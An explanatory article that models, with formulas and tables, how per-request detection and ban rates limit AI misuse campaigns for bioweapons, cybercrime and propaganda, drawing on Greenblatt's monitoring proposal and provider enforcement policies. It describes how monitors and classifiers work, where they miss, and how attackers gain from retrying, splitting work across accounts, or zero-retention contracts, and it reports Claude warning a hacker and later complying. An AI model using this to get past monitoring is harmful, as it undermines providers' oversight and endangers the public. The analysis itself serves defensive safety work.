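# How likely an AI misuse campaign is to succeed when every attempt risks detection

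## Attempts, flags and bans on a monitored AI service

A misuse campaign is a sustained effort by one person or group to get all the harmful help they need for some goal from an AI service. These services run large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on request. The companies behind them forbid uses such as developing biological weapons and attacking computer networks, and they monitor traffic for signs of those uses. Every request in a campaign therefore risks a ban, and even if the risk per request is small, it accumulates for someone who needs to make a hundred.

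Detection across repeated attempts matters because a single answer is seldom enough to cause serious harm. According to *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), OpenAI worked with biology and security experts and concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system. The company therefore set out to detect prolonged patterns of malicious use instead of trying to block every dangerous question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its strongest models, describes the same approach. OpenAI is less concerned about one answer getting past one layer of defence because it expects an attacker to need repeated troubleshooting, and it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to create friction. OpenAI presents this expectation as a hypothesis about attackers, not as a measurement.

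All of this applies only to hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, so the provider receives every request. Some developers release models for anyone to download. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview for policymakers, points out that users of a downloaded model can often disable its filters by changing a few lines of code, and that nobody can reliably oversee what they do with it. Because a downloaded model sends no record of its use to anyone, making more requests does not raise the attacker's risk of detection.

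### The path of one request

When a user of a hosted service sends a request that the provider's rules forbid, the first obstacle is the model, which developers train to decline such requests. The threshold for declining can vary between users. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applies a stricter setting to accounts it already rates as higher risk, so the model declines a wider range of ambiguous requests about computer security.

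Developers back up the model's own training with classifiers, separate programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a hypothetical developer. An input classifier checks each request, immediately rejects harmful ones and logs the incident. If a request gets through, an output classifier checks the request and the answer together, and can also block and log.

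OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the two-tier monitoring system the company uses. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety rules, sorts the answer into a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses of the two larger GPT-5.6 models, additional classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while composing an answer. If these classifiers detect signs that the answer is becoming harmful, the system pauses it partway through until a separate check clears or stops it.

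OpenAI tested the two-tier system on deliberately difficult examples, and it identified 94.8% of the dangerous material in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. These figures measure how often the monitor recognises a dangerous example. They are not the chance of a ban, which requires several further steps. The test set also mixed borderline cases from real traffic with synthetic ones, so the rate against an actual campaign could be higher or lower.

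A user whose query is blocked may still get a reply from a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reported that the service would fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, for high-risk queries.

A flagged exchange then goes to review, which may happen after the user has left. OpenAI explains in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that blocking a response also triggers automated review, with human review when needed. At Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, authorised employees examine flagged prompts and answers and confirm or correct the automatic classification. Once this process confirms that abusive behaviour has reached a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer. It skips human review for customers it has approved for "modified abuse monitoring".

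Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, the developer warns the user and then bans the account. In sufficiently egregious cases, a person reviews the log and reports the user to the authorities. Real providers follow roughly this order. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its rules, and lists repeated violations among its grounds for a ban.

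Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. The bans cover every kind of breach, including use from unsupported countries, so the total is weak evidence of how often Anthropic stops a dangerous campaign.

### Refusal, block, flag and ban

Everyday talk of a request "getting caught" runs together four different events.

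| Event | What happens | Effect on the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model itself declines to help | No answer; by itself, no record and no penalty |
| Block | A separate system rejects the request or withholds the answer | No answer from that model; usually an entry in a log |
| Flag | A monitor marks the request or the user as suspicious | Perhaps nothing at first; the mark may lead to review |
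| Ban | The provider removes access for an account, a person or an organisation | The campaign stops, at least on that account |

Refusals, flags and blocks can occur in almost any combination. A model may refuse a user fifty times without producing one flag. A monitor may flag a request without stopping the answer, so the user gets the information even though a reviewer has evidence of the request. A reviewer may also find that a block was an error and take no further action.

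For someone planning a campaign, the most important thing about a failed attempt is whether it leaves a record. If a refusal leaves no record, the attacker loses only time and can keep rephrasing the request, which raises the chance that one attempt succeeds. One of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra accounts for this by giving simulated attackers n attempts on the bare model and counting the defence as successful only if the model withholds unsafe help in all n.

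Banning users for failed attempts can greatly lower an attacker's chance of success, even if the model gets no better at refusing. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model refuses a forbidden request 98% of the time and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries fifty times then has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Now suppose the provider records failures, each failure carries a 10% chance of a ban, and successful attempts go unnoticed. On each attempt, the attacker has a 2% chance of getting the answer and a 9.8% chance of being banned, and otherwise tries again. A ban is therefore almost five times as likely to come first, and the attacker's chance of getting the answer falls to about 17%.

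In practice, the line between a bare refusal and a recorded failure is less clear. OpenAI runs its two-tier monitor over all conversations with GPT-5.6, so a request that the model refuses can still be flagged. OpenAI also treats repeated attempts to get practical biological help beyond its policy limits as possible grounds for action against the account. A refusal is more likely to have no consequences for the user on an unmonitored service, or on a topic that the service's monitors do not cover.

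How much of a record exists also depends on the customer's contract. Some businesses use OpenAI's models under zero data retention, which means the company keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, until recently, the safety systems compatible with this arrangement evaluated each interaction individually. A new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under keys the customer holds, and OpenAI's staff receive only a narrow signal about the type of risk.

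Anthropic at first judged that it needed to keep the content itself. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) quoted the company's argument that 30 days of retention was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks spread over several requests. Business customers objected, and Anthropic withdrew the requirement within three months of introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A hosted service therefore does not always keep its traffic, although it always has access to it as it passes through.

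### OpenAI's enforcement steps

OpenAI has published its rules in more detail than most, and they differ between its products. Other companies build its models into their own software through its API, so one paying organisation may serve thousands of end users. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that these organisations attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a stable code that distinguishes end users without revealing their names.

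Under the checks that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds first receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. It acts faster against individual end users. When it has high confidence that a user has violated its policy, it blocks that user's identifier completely, and it says it cannot currently unblock identifiers. It describes no warning or human review at this step, and it leaves the organisation to stop the blocked user from opening a new account. The whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI currently blocks identifiers only for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A milder measure is to delay an answer while it runs additional checks, which OpenAI says it may do.

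The rules for cybersecurity are gentler, partly because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that suspicious activity above certain thresholds may lead to a temporary loss of access. If an organisation supplies identifiers for its end users, OpenAI can limit the loss to one user, after human review and warnings; otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. Customers who disagree with the decision can ask for access to be restored before the seven-day period ends.

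OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post about threats and violence, describes how trained staff review flagged ChatGPT accounts and conversations. The staff consider the context, including patterns of behaviour over time, and can dismiss the flag. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately and may ban the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

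OpenAI also has measures short of a ban for flagged accounts. For its most capable models, it may add monitoring, move an account to stricter blocking, prompt the user to apply for a programme for vetted professionals, or restrict only the biological or cybersecurity capabilities. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain", meaning one where the same knowledge serves both harmless and harmful ends. An attacker may therefore lose the useful part of the service without losing the account.

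### Probability per attempt, independence and survival

An attempt is one request sent to the model as part of a campaign. The detection rate, d, is the probability that one attempt leads to a ban, after flagging and any human review. It can be far lower than the share of dangerous requests that a monitor recognises. For example, if a monitor flags 80% of a campaign's requests and one flag in ten leads to a ban (both numbers are invented), d is 8%. OpenAI has published figures for the share its monitors recognise, but it puts no number on "high confidence", and its enforcement thresholds vary by product and change over time, so an outsider cannot work out d from the rules alone.

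The survival probability is the probability that the campaign as a whole gets everything it needs before the provider stops it. A user who is refused a hundred times and never banned keeps the account but does not count as surviving, because they have gained nothing. A ban that arrives after the last useful answer is too late to stop the campaign, though it may still help the police.

Calculating a campaign's chance of success from the odds of a single attempt requires knowing whether the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Suppose that they are, that d, the chance that an attempt leads to a ban, is 1%, and that every attempt that doesn't lead to a ban brings a useful answer. The campaign then has a 99% chance of getting past the first attempt, a 98.01% chance (99% of 99%) of getting past the first two, and about a 37% chance of getting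 past a hundred.

On real services, attempts are not independent, and earlier ones can raise or lower the risk of later ones. OpenAI's rules for organisations deliberately make a request riskier for the sender after a week of warnings than on the first day. Repetition can also be safer for an attacker than multiplying the odds for each attempt suggests. A monitor may miss a certain kind of request every time, so if the first request passes unnoticed, the next ninety-nine of the same kind are more likely to pass too.

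## The basic calculation: small risks compound over many requests

If every attempt in a campaign carries the same detection rate d, independently of the others, and every undetected attempt brings a useful answer, the attacker's chance of getting past n attempts is 1 − d multiplied by itself n times:

survival = (1 − d)^n

The 37% chance of getting past a hundred attempts at 1% each is one case of this formula. Other combinations give:

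| Detection rate (d) | Survival over 10 attempts | Over 100 attempts | Over 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 20% | 11% | practically zero | practically zero |

When d is small, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on n × d, so making ten times as many attempts lowers it about as much as a tenfold rise in the detection rate. The chance of survival is about 37% when n × d is 1 and below 1% when it is 5.

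Under the same assumptions, an attacker makes an average of 1/d attempts, counting the one that leads to the ban. The attacker always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − d, a third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. The sum 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … equals 1/d. At a detection rate of 5%, the average is 20 attempts.

The average of 20 attempts is a poor guide to when a campaign will end. With a 5% risk of detection per attempt, about half of all attackers have been caught by the 14th attempt, while a few last far longer than 20. A campaign that needs 20 answers still has a 36% chance of getting them all.

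Safety researchers more often use this arithmetic to show how repetition helps an attacker who faces no penalty for failed tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on measuring jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own rules), gives an example in which a 1% chance of success per try becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success within 90 tries and 98% within 400.

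*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) combined this effect with the risk of detection in a model of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get into an organisation's systems. The attackers win if at least one recipient clicks and nobody, human or machine, reports any of the messages. Each extra message makes both a click and a report more likely, so there is a best number to send. With automated detection that is 25% effective, the best number is two, which gives a 28% chance of an undetected intrusion. A phisher can stop at two because one click is enough, but someone who needs a hundred answers from an AI model has to keep making requests, each of which risks detection.

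### Greenblatt's proposal

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, based a plan for AI companies on this arithmetic. A decade of research had made only slow progress on models that resist jailbreaks, but Greenblatt argued that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse with models no more resistant than Claude 2 or GPT-4 if it monitored requests and banned the people who made harmful ones. He first made the argument in an online comment on 12 December 2023 and published it as a post on 16 January 2024.

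Greenblatt considered a small team of attackers who wanted to make a biological weapon but were not leading experts. They would get stuck without help, and a model could get them past the obstacles by giving them the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. He assumed this would take at least hundreds of requests and possibly thousands.

Under the plan, the company removes biology data from its general model's training data. Customers who need biology use a separate service, at perhaps five times the price, and have to prove who they are, for example with a passport. Several monitoring models check the traffic on that service, and biology experts review the exchanges that look most suspicious. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the person permanently and refers the case to the FBI. The company also permanently bans anyone who attempts a jailbreak.

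Greenblatt then asked how good the monitors would have to be. Suppose the company can have people review only 0.1% of requests. Almost all requests are innocent, so the monitors must flag no more than about 0.1% of innocent ones. Suppose that at that rate they catch only 5% of a competent attacker's harmful requests, and that the attacker needs 100. The chance that all 100 go undetected is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the company catches the attacker 99.4% of the time.

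Greenblatt chose these numbers for illustration, and none is a measurement. The 5% is the share of harmful requests that monitors pass to human reviewers, so it equals d only if the reviewers recognise every one as harmful. If they recognised half, d would be 2.5% and the company would catch 92% of attackers.

He also proposed a test before launch. Teams of experts in biology and language models, who know the defences in outline, would try to make about 50 varied harmful requests, and the company would want to be very likely to catch them. A detection rate of 5% per request would catch such a team 92% of the time. Catching it 99% of the time would take a rate of 8.8%, so passing the test could require a higher detection rate than the one in the worked example.

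The figure of 99.4% rests on six premises, and much of the plan exists to make them true:

- A campaign needs many requests. Greenblatt concedes in a footnote that between 1 and 30 very good answers might be enough to be dangerous, though he doubts it.
- Each request carries a fresh, independent risk. The company would use several different monitors, some of which see only the request or only the answer, so that fooling one does not mean fooling them all.
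- The company can set detection high enough without punishing innocent users. Expert review stands between a flag and a ban.
- One detection ends the campaign. Identity checks make it hard to open a second account, and the company might also ban close associates.
- Detection comes in time. The company could pause users with many flagged requests until reviewers have caught up.
- Few people try.

Each of these assumptions can fail on a real service, and the following sections examine them. The first covers the number of people who try, because its effect follows directly from the formula.

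### When many people try

Greenblatt himself raised the objection that if more than 200 people tried to make biological weapons with the service, one of them might get lucky. Each attacker fails with probability 99.4%, so all 200 fail with probability 0.994^200, or about 30%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. With roughly 117 attackers, that chance is about 50%.

The attackers don't have to be active at the same time. Twenty attackers a year for ten years would give the same 70%, if neither the monitors nor the attackers improved.

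The calculation also treats all 200 attackers as equally skilled. Suppose ten of them are good enough to face a detection rate of 2%, while the other 190 still face 5%. The average detection rate falls only from 5% to 4.85%, but the chance of at least one success rises from 70% to 92%. The ten skilled attackers alone have a 76% chance of at least one success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* makes a similar point about attack success rates, that applying the formula to an average does not generally give the same result as averaging the outcomes. A provider that tests its monitors on typical attackers will therefore underestimate its risk.

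It is hard to establish how many people would try. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation, published on 25 July 2026, which found that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. That is the same order of magnitude as Greenblatt's 200, but asking a question is very different from running a campaign. Some of these users may have been curious, and others may have wanted to poison one person.

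Clymer and colleagues use a much stricter definition in their safety case, counting only people who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. (They call this a "misuse attempt", but it is closer to a campaign as defined here.) Nobody has published a count using that definition. If 300 people asked and one in ten went on to run a full campaign, there would be 30 attackers and a 16% chance that at least one succeeded. If one in a hundred did, there would be three attackers and a chance of just under 2%. Both fractions are invented, and the result depends heavily on which is closer to the real one.

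State-backed researchers are a separate group. For *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for both harmful and beneficial use. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its published cases intended harm. On this evidence, Greenblatt's premise could well hold for people determined enough to complete a campaign, but it plainly fails for people willing to ask a dangerous question, who are the first to show up in monitoring.

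### Closing access after several cases

Greenblatt answers the objection with a rule for reacting to attackers as they appear. If more than three FBI investigations are open into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company must either shut down the biology service or make detection substantially more reliable. It could improve detection by paying for more human review and raising the price. It could also study the cases to see how well its safeguards had worked.

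In principle the rule is very effective. Suppose that attackers arrive one after another, that each one the company catches becomes an open case immediately, and that the company shuts the service at the fourth case. The chance that anyone succeeds before the shutdown is 2.3%, compared with 70% if the service stays open to all 200 attackers. At these detection rates, the company catches about 168 attackers for each one who succeeds, so it is very likely to get several warnings before its first failure.

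The rule can still work if all the attackers start at once. At a detection rate of 5%, about ten of the 200 would be caught on their first request, long before anyone had made a hundred. Delay is the greater danger. If 50 campaigns finished before the fourth case opened, the chance of at least one success would be 26%. If all 200 did, it would be back to 70%.

Tightening detection is a weaker response than closing the service. Raising d from 5% to 6.5% would cut each later attacker's chance of success to a fifth of what it was. But if the company did this after the fourth case and kept the service open to the remaining 196 attackers, the chance of at least one success would still be about 23%.

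The rule counts FBI investigations, which is a practical weakness because a company can ban many people without causing one. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal's investigation, reported that OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but referred none of the incidents to the authorities. The law did not require it to. OpenAI says in its account of how it handles violent users that most enforcement, including bans, stays between the company and the user. A service could therefore receive hundreds of alarming requests without the FBI opening an investigation.

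A company could count its own confirmed cases instead. It could start with the kind of cases OpenAI already investigates in depth, a limited set of potentially serious ones whose risk is assessed using structured criteria. The company would then have to decide which cases qualify. If every research effort in Anthropic's 30-day search had counted, the total would have been more than ten times a limit of three, even though most of the work was ordinary science. But the company might reach the limit too late if it counted only cases with clear evidence of intent. Neither count would include attackers whom the monitors never notice, so the rule offers no protection against them.

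A company must also be willing to act on the rule. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had closed access to a leading model after the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for all users outside the United States. This shows that a shutdown is feasible, but Anthropic acted under government pressure, not because of a limit it had set for itself.

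Closing a service also hurts its legitimate users. In a blog post about the episode, Willison (2026), a software developer, complained that non-technical decision-makers looked ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code. A commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* argued that a biology student who risked being banned by accident would choose a competitor with weaker safeguards, and might pay more for it. Companies would then have a commercial reason to set the limit high or interpret it generously.

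Greenblatt therefore answers the mathematical objection better than the practical one. The reply would work for a company that confirms cases within days, counts them itself and commits in advance to closing the service.

### The detection rate at which the defender gains the advantage

Against a single attacker, the odds are even when (1 − d)^n = 0.5. Solving for d gives

d = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

which is about 0.69/n when n is large. For a campaign of 100 attempts, the defender is the favourite as soon as the detection rate passes 0.7%.

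A 50% chance of success is far too high when success could mean a biological attack. A stricter target is to keep the chance that any of 200 attackers succeeds at 1%. Each attacker's probability of surviving undetected, s, must then satisfy (1 − s)^200 = 0.99, which makes s about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. If each attacker needs n requests, the required detection rate per request is 1 − s^(1/n).

| Attempts needed (n) | Detection rate for even odds against one attacker | Detection rate for a 1% chance of any success among 200 attackers |
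|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 99.995% |

Greenblatt's illustrative rate of 5% is about seven times the break-even rate for one attacker who needs 100 answers, but only about half of what the stricter target requires. If the service closed at the fourth case, a rate of 5.8% would be enough to keep the risk to 1% under the favourable assumptions above.

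The number of attempts each campaign needs affects the required detection rate much more than the number of attackers does. With 200 attackers and 100 attempts per campaign, the required rate is 9.4%. Increasing the number of attackers to 2,000 would raise it only to 11.5%, while reducing the number of attempts to 10 would raise it to 63%. A provider therefore needs a more accurate estimate of how many attempts a campaign takes than of how many people will try.

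When a campaign takes only one request (n = 1), the risk of detection does not compound. The monitor may then miss only one harmful request in 20,000, which is close to the near-perfect reliability that Greenblatt's plan was meant to make unnecessary. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor recognised 94.8% of dangerous biology material. In the best case, where every recognised request led to an immediate ban and the misses were independent, that rate would meet the stricter target only for campaigns of four or more requests. If campaigns took a single request, about ten of the 200 attackers would succeed.

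Greenblatt's own figure, a 5% risk of detection per request, gives weak protection against short campaigns. An attacker who needs 30 answers has a 21% chance of getting them all, and one who needs 10 has a 60% chance. Another commenter on the post expected models to become better than human experts in some dangerous fields, and then a handful of answers might be enough. Greenblatt agreed that this seemed right, but thought it might happen only after AI had transformed the world.

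### Harm that grows with volume

A provider that fears a biological attack cares about the chance that anyone succeeds, because one success could be a catastrophe. Greenblatt treated cybercrime differently. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so unless a model is vastly better than they are, it adds to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper. He suggested that a company could keep the resulting damage below $100 million by keeping cybercrime requests below about 100,000, which works out at $1,000 of damage per request.

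With this aim, the useful quantity is 1/d, the average number of attempts up to and including the one that causes a ban. If an attacker uses each account until the provider bans it, and the last attempt yields nothing, an account provides 1/d − 1 useful answers on average. That is 19 answers at a detection rate of 5%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. A limit of 100,000 answers would therefore allow about 5,300 attacker accounts at 5%, 1,000 at 1% and 100 at 0.1%.

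An attacker who returns under a new name undermines the defence much less in the cybercrime case than in the biological case. A second account gives the biological attacker another chance to finish the campaign, but it adds an average of only 19 answers to the cybercrime total of 100,000. However, the defender in the cybercrime case does not benefit from compounding. Doubling the detection probability d from 5% to 10% roughly halves the total misuse, whereas it cuts the survival probability of a 100-attempt campaign by a factor of more than 200.

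Greenblatt's measures for cybercrime are looser as a result. A company cannot easily confine hacking ability to a separate service, because its main model will probably have it too. The company may also be unable to check every customer's identity. People would review perhaps the most suspicious 0.01% of requests. The company would also estimate the total number of cybercrime requests and the damage they cause, and introduce identity checks if the damage passed a threshold.

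Propaganda also does its harm through volume. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) assumes that a propagandist who is detected loses between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, opens a new account and carries on. If the provider detected one output in a hundred (an invented rate), a campaign of 10,000 posts would be interrupted about 100 times and lose between 50 and 200 hours. The propagandist would still finish the campaign, even though the survival formula would give it almost no chance of avoiding detection.

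Real operations can be much larger. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps whose operators used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. More than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The operators used many throwaway accounts, and no single exchange revealed the deception, so a monitor that checked messages one at a time had little to detect.

This field also has far more attackers. Jengar (2026), in *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic*, reported that 560 of 832 accounts Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 had used AI to prepare cyberattacks. These figures include only accounts that Anthropic caught and analysed. If 560 separate attackers each had the 0.6% chance of success from Greenblatt's biological example, there would be a 96% chance that at least one would succeed. With so many attackers, it is more realistic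 to aim to limit the number of successes than to prevent them all.

The weak point in the cybercrime calculation is the figure of $1,000 per request. Greenblatt made the estimate when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, and because it is an average, a few very damaging campaigns could make it wrong. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. If one intrusion can reach that many victims, capping total requests no longer limits the damage, and the provider again has to worry about the chance that any one campaign succeeds.

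## How many attempts a campaign needs

The basic formula assumes that every undetected attempt brings a useful answer. But an attacker may have to ask many times before the model helps, and every attempt risks a ban. The length of a campaign therefore depends on how many useful steps (answers that advance the campaign) the goal requires and how often an attempt produces one. The attacker needs k useful steps, and u is the chance that a single attempt produces one without being detected.

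### The race between useful answers and a ban

Each attempt yields a useful answer undetected (probability u), leads to a ban (probability d), or does neither, in which case the attacker tries again. The attacker gets the next useful answer on the first try with probability u, on the second with probability (1 − u − d) × u, on the third with probability (1 − u − d)² × u, and so on. These terms add up to u/(u + d), the probability of getting the next useful answer before a ban. Attempts that do neither delay the outcome but don't change this probability.

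To get k useful answers, the attacker has to win this race k times in a row. If attempts are independent and both probabilities stay constant,

survival = (u/(u + d))^k

Suppose the attacker needs 20 useful answers, and each attempt has a 10% chance (u) of yielding one and a 1% chance (d) of a ban. The attacker gets each useful answer before being banned with probability 10/11, or 91%, and gets all 20 with a probability of about 15%. The basic formula with 20 attempts would have given 82%. The 15% figure is lower because 20 useful answers take about 200 attempts, each of which risks a ban. If every undetected attempt were useful, u would equal 1 − d and the two formulas would agree.

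The campaign's chance of survival depends only on k and the ratio d/u. That chance is 50% when (1 + d/u)^k = 2, which gives d/u = 2^(1/k) − 1, or about 0.69/k when k is large.

| Useful answers needed (k) | Survival when d/u is 0.1 | d/u for even odds | d/u that holds survival to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1 | 99 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 15% | 0.035 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.007% | 0.007 | 0.047 |

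For a campaign of 20 useful steps with u at 10%, the defender becomes the favourite once d passes 0.35%.

### Refusals that ban nobody

If failed attempts carry no penalty, an attacker who needs a single answer will eventually get it, however small the chance of success on each attempt (u). *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) proves a version of this for programs that write, test and refine jailbreaks automatically. Against a defence that only blocks, the program's chance of success approaches 100% as it makes more attempts, provided its chance of finding an opening doesn't shrink toward zero during the search. The risk of a ban on each attempt (d) limits the attacker's overall chance of success. With u at 10% and d at 1%, an attacker who never gives up has only a 91% chance of getting one answer. If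 d were equal to u, that chance would be 50%.

Refusals and blocks lower u, so the attacker has to make more attempts, and accept more risk, for each useful answer. Halving u helps the defender exactly as much as doubling d. In the example with 20 steps, cutting u from 10% to 5% lowers survival from 15% to 2.6%, with d unchanged.

OpenAI measured how often its models respond safely to biology prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses, before any separate monitor intervenes. The rate rose from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra, so unsafe answers fell from 8.9% to 3.0%. If every unsafe answer were a useful step and each attempt had a 1% chance of being detected, an attacker who needed 20 steps would have had a 12% chance of completing them before being detected with the older model and a 0.3% chance with the newer one.

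Another test suggests a much higher u. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor. If u is the remaining 17.1%, the same attacker would have a 32% chance of success. The true u is probably lower, since answers short of a refusal vary in how risky they are, as SecureBio noted in its assessment of the older model. Still, the defender's position depends heavily on u, which two reputable tests put at 3% and 17%. Stricter refusals also block more harmless requests, and the share that got through in SecureBio's test fell from 99% to 95.3%.

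A provider can lower u without refusing requests outright. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, describes a middle category of biological content that could be dangerous but also has legitimate scientific uses. OpenAI's system typically answers requests for such content only in general terms, so an attacker uses up an attempt and gets little help.

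All this assumes that refused attempts carry some risk of a ban. If a provider investigated only the requests that its model answered, halving u would also halve d, and the attacker's chance of finishing would stay the same. OpenAI monitors every conversation, including those in which the model refuses, which is part of why its refusals lower an attacker's chance of finishing.

When an attacker needs only one answer, refusals are essential because bans can't make up for a model that answers too often. Since u and d can't add up to more than 100%, a provider can keep the attacker's chance of success to 1% only if the model gives the answer on at most 1% of attempts (u ≤ 1%).

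### Evidence on the length of campaigns

Estimates of k for biological weapons come mainly from expert judgement. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company and outside specialists mapped how different attackers might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus. They collected dozens of tactics and techniques and identified the critical steps, which attackers cannot skip, many kinds of attackers share, and AI centrally helps with. OpenAI based its estimate of weeks or months of use on this map, but did not publish the number of critical steps or convert the weeks into requests. The number of tactics cannot be used as k, because it includes alternatives that a single attacker would not need.

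*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how many prompts people sent to AI models during harmless laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off, and the rest had only the ordinary internet. Participants in the AI group each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the 37 sessions that a typical participant attended. In that group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

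If a malicious novice needed 850 prompts, a ban risk of 0.08% per prompt would give the provider an even chance of banning them before they finished. But the trial doesn't show that a biological campaign takes 850 prompts. Most participants failed after sending that many, and those who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, the task for which Hong and colleagues had enough successes to check. Participants struggled partly because they lacked hands-on skill, which more answers may not supply. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Many prompts in a real campaign would also be routine laboratory questions, which a provider could hardly ban anyone for asking.

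At least one count is available from a real cybercrime campaign. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*, a lone hacker used Anthropic's coding agent and an OpenAI model to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The hacker sent 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, or about 120 prompts per agency. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* adds that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, so the hacker lost only one attempt.

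At a constant detection rate of 1%, someone using one account would have had about a one in 56,000 chance of sending 1,088 prompts without a ban. The detection rate would have to be about 0.06% for even odds. The hacker divided the work between two companies and used more than one account, so the true rate for each account could have been higher. The case is also a biased sample of one, since a campaign that a provider stopped on its tenth prompt would not have made the news. Even so, it shows that serious attackers sometimes need hundreds of requests and can send them without being stopped in time.

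### When a handful of answers might be enough

Greenblatt's footnote about campaigns of 1 to 30 requests describes two ways so few requests might be dangerous. A model might supply exceptionally good high-level ideas, or it might work like a far better search engine and point the user to the ideal source. With u at 10% and d at 1%, an attacker who needed one useful answer would have a 91% chance of getting it. The chance would be 39% for ten answers and 6% for 30, so the defence could be anywhere from nearly worthless to fairly strong within Greenblatt's range.

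The commenter who expected better-than-expert models to make short campaigns dangerous cited AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as an early example of such a model. The commenter added that these models would also attract states and other well-resourced attackers, who have little reason to use a model that is only as good as the experts they can hire. The defender would then face shorter campaigns by people who are better at avoiding detection.

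In his reply, Greenblatt's example of a transformed world was one where AI had made all human labour obsolete. The main exception he saw to this timing was specialised systems that do most of the work of designing drugs, viruses or proteins from start to finish. He hoped their narrow use would let a person check every request, but he still found the prospect frightening.

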